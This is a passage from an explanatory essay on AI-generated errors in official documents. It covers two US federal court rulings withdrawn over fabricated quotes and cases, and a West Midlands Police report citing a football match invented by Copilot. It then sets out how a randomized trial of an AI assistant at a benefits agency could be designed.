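False output has already reached official documents, including two rulings by US federal judges. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals's court in New Jersey issued an opinion allowing shareholders to continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the opinion treated claims in three earlier cases as successful when judges had dismissed them. The opinion also quoted sentences that the cited decisions did not contain, and attributed to the company statements that nobody had accused it of making.

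A lawyer for CorMedix listed the errors in a letter on 22 July, and Judge Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) later told the federal courts' administrative office that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy, and that staff had then issued an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks.

The errors did not change the result for CorMedix. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals's corrected opinion, in late August, again declined to dismiss the suit. But lawyers suing another drug company had already cited the first version to support their own case. After their opponents pointed out some of the errors, the lawyers said they would withdraw the citation.

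The other ruling, by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi on 20 July, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. The state's lawyers asked the court to correct the order.

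Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the court had again issued an unreviewed draft. He replaced the order on 23 July and maintained that the errors had not affected the core legal reasoning or the judgment. In his chambers, a second clerk must now review every draft, and staff must attach printed copies of all cited cases. Neals put his ban on generative AI into writing.

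Both courts had a review process, but the draft did not go through it. The losing side's lawyers found the errors because they had the skill to check the ruling and a strong reason to do so. The warehouse worker also has a strong reason to check his refusal letter, but he lacks the skill, and the letter may contain no citation he could look up.

### A football match that never happened

The best-documented case outside the courts concerns police advice in Birmingham. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October a safety advisory group, convened by the city council, decided that Maccabi fans should not attend. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder when the club played in Amsterdam in 2024.

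On 24 October, as the group reconsidered its advice, the police gave it a written report that mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. One interviewee told the chief inspector of constabulary that the claim had come from a search using Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*).

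The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. Other AI output came earlier, though. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some gathered through an AI search. The letter claimed, for example, that people had been thrown into the river. Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had been thrown into a canal. The committee does not specify which of the letter's claims came from AI, so they can't all be blamed on Copilot.

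It is also unclear whether the ban depended on the letter's inaccuracies. Police officers did not repeat them when they briefed the group on 16 October, although Cooke points out that the commanders would have had them in mind. The force also had real intelligence about protests and threats to the visiting fans. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief, had influenced the force's advice. This resembles selective adherence, because officers who already thought the fans unusually dangerous had little reason to question an output that matched their view.

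It took outsiders months to establish what had happened. *The Sunday Times* checked the force's account with Dutch police and published the Dutch denials in late November, after the match. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a committee of MPs in December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping", and in January that the force did not use AI. He corrected this on 12 January, and the committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence.

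The discovery came too late for the fans, but it had large effects on the institution. Harris's *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (2026) reports that the affair forced Guildford out. The force's use of Copilot was still suspended in March (Police Oracle, *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban*, 2026). By September, the inspectorate was calling for a government review of public safety arrangements at events (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

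These cases weaken the argument that colleagues and serious consequences will stop the errors seen in experiments. The judges and senior police officers had reputations at stake and colleagues whose job was to check their work. Cooke found that some of the material in the October report had never passed through the force's own intelligence unit, so the unit had no chance to catch errors in it.

The cases can't show how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many rulings and police reports staff prepared with AI without trouble. They also overrepresent errors that are easy to disprove, such as a match that never happened or a quotation that isn't in the cited case. Checking for false statements would not have exposed a police summary that was accurate in every sentence but left out the threats to the fans.

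### A trial inside an institution

Better evidence would come from randomly assigning access to an assistant within a working institution and tracking the effects of the decisions. The JudgeGPT trial came closest to this, but it could not show whether the rulings were right.

A national benefits agency could run a randomized trial while introducing an assistant. It can't train every office at once, so it could draw lots to decide which offices go first and compare them for a year with those still waiting. Assigning whole offices is better than assigning individual caseworkers, because caseworkers share tips and cover for one another.

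However, the agency then needs many more claims, because claims decided in the same office tend to resemble each other. If there were 40 offices, 200 claims from each and a modest correlation of 0.02 between claims in the same office, the 8,000 claims would contain about as much information as 1,600 unrelated ones (8,000 divided by 1 + 199 × 0.02).

The researchers would need to record several things that the existing studies mostly miss:

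- **The decision:** what the model produced, what the caseworker decided, and whether independent experts, who did not know which offices had the assistant, agreed with her on a random sample of files.
- **The challenge:** who appealed, who had help with the appeal, and who won.
- **Compliance:** whether claimants attended reassessments and sent the documents that the office asked for.
- **The outcome:** whether claimants were in work, in debt or in worse health a year later.

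Researchers would have to break all of this down by claimants' language, sex, ethnicity, type of condition and access to a lawyer, which would require a much larger trial. To detect a difference in the assistant's effect between two equally large groups, they need about four times as many claims as they need to detect an average effect of the same size, and about eleven times as many if one group makes up only a tenth of claimants. A trial just large enough to measure the average effect would probably miss harm to people with relapsing conditions, even if the harm was considerable.

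Some of this evidence may come first from medicine. Park reports that Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study MAI-DxO with real emergency and hospital patients. To answer the questions about authority and inequality as well as accuracy, the study would have to record whether patients followed their prescribed treatment and compare the results between groups of patients.

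The supplier may well replace the model before a year-long trial ends. The agency can measure the new model's accuracy in an afternoon by running it on closed files, but this won't show how caseworkers respond to it. The trial should therefore measure separately how caseworkers respond when the model is right and when it is wrong, and repeat both measurements after each major change of model.
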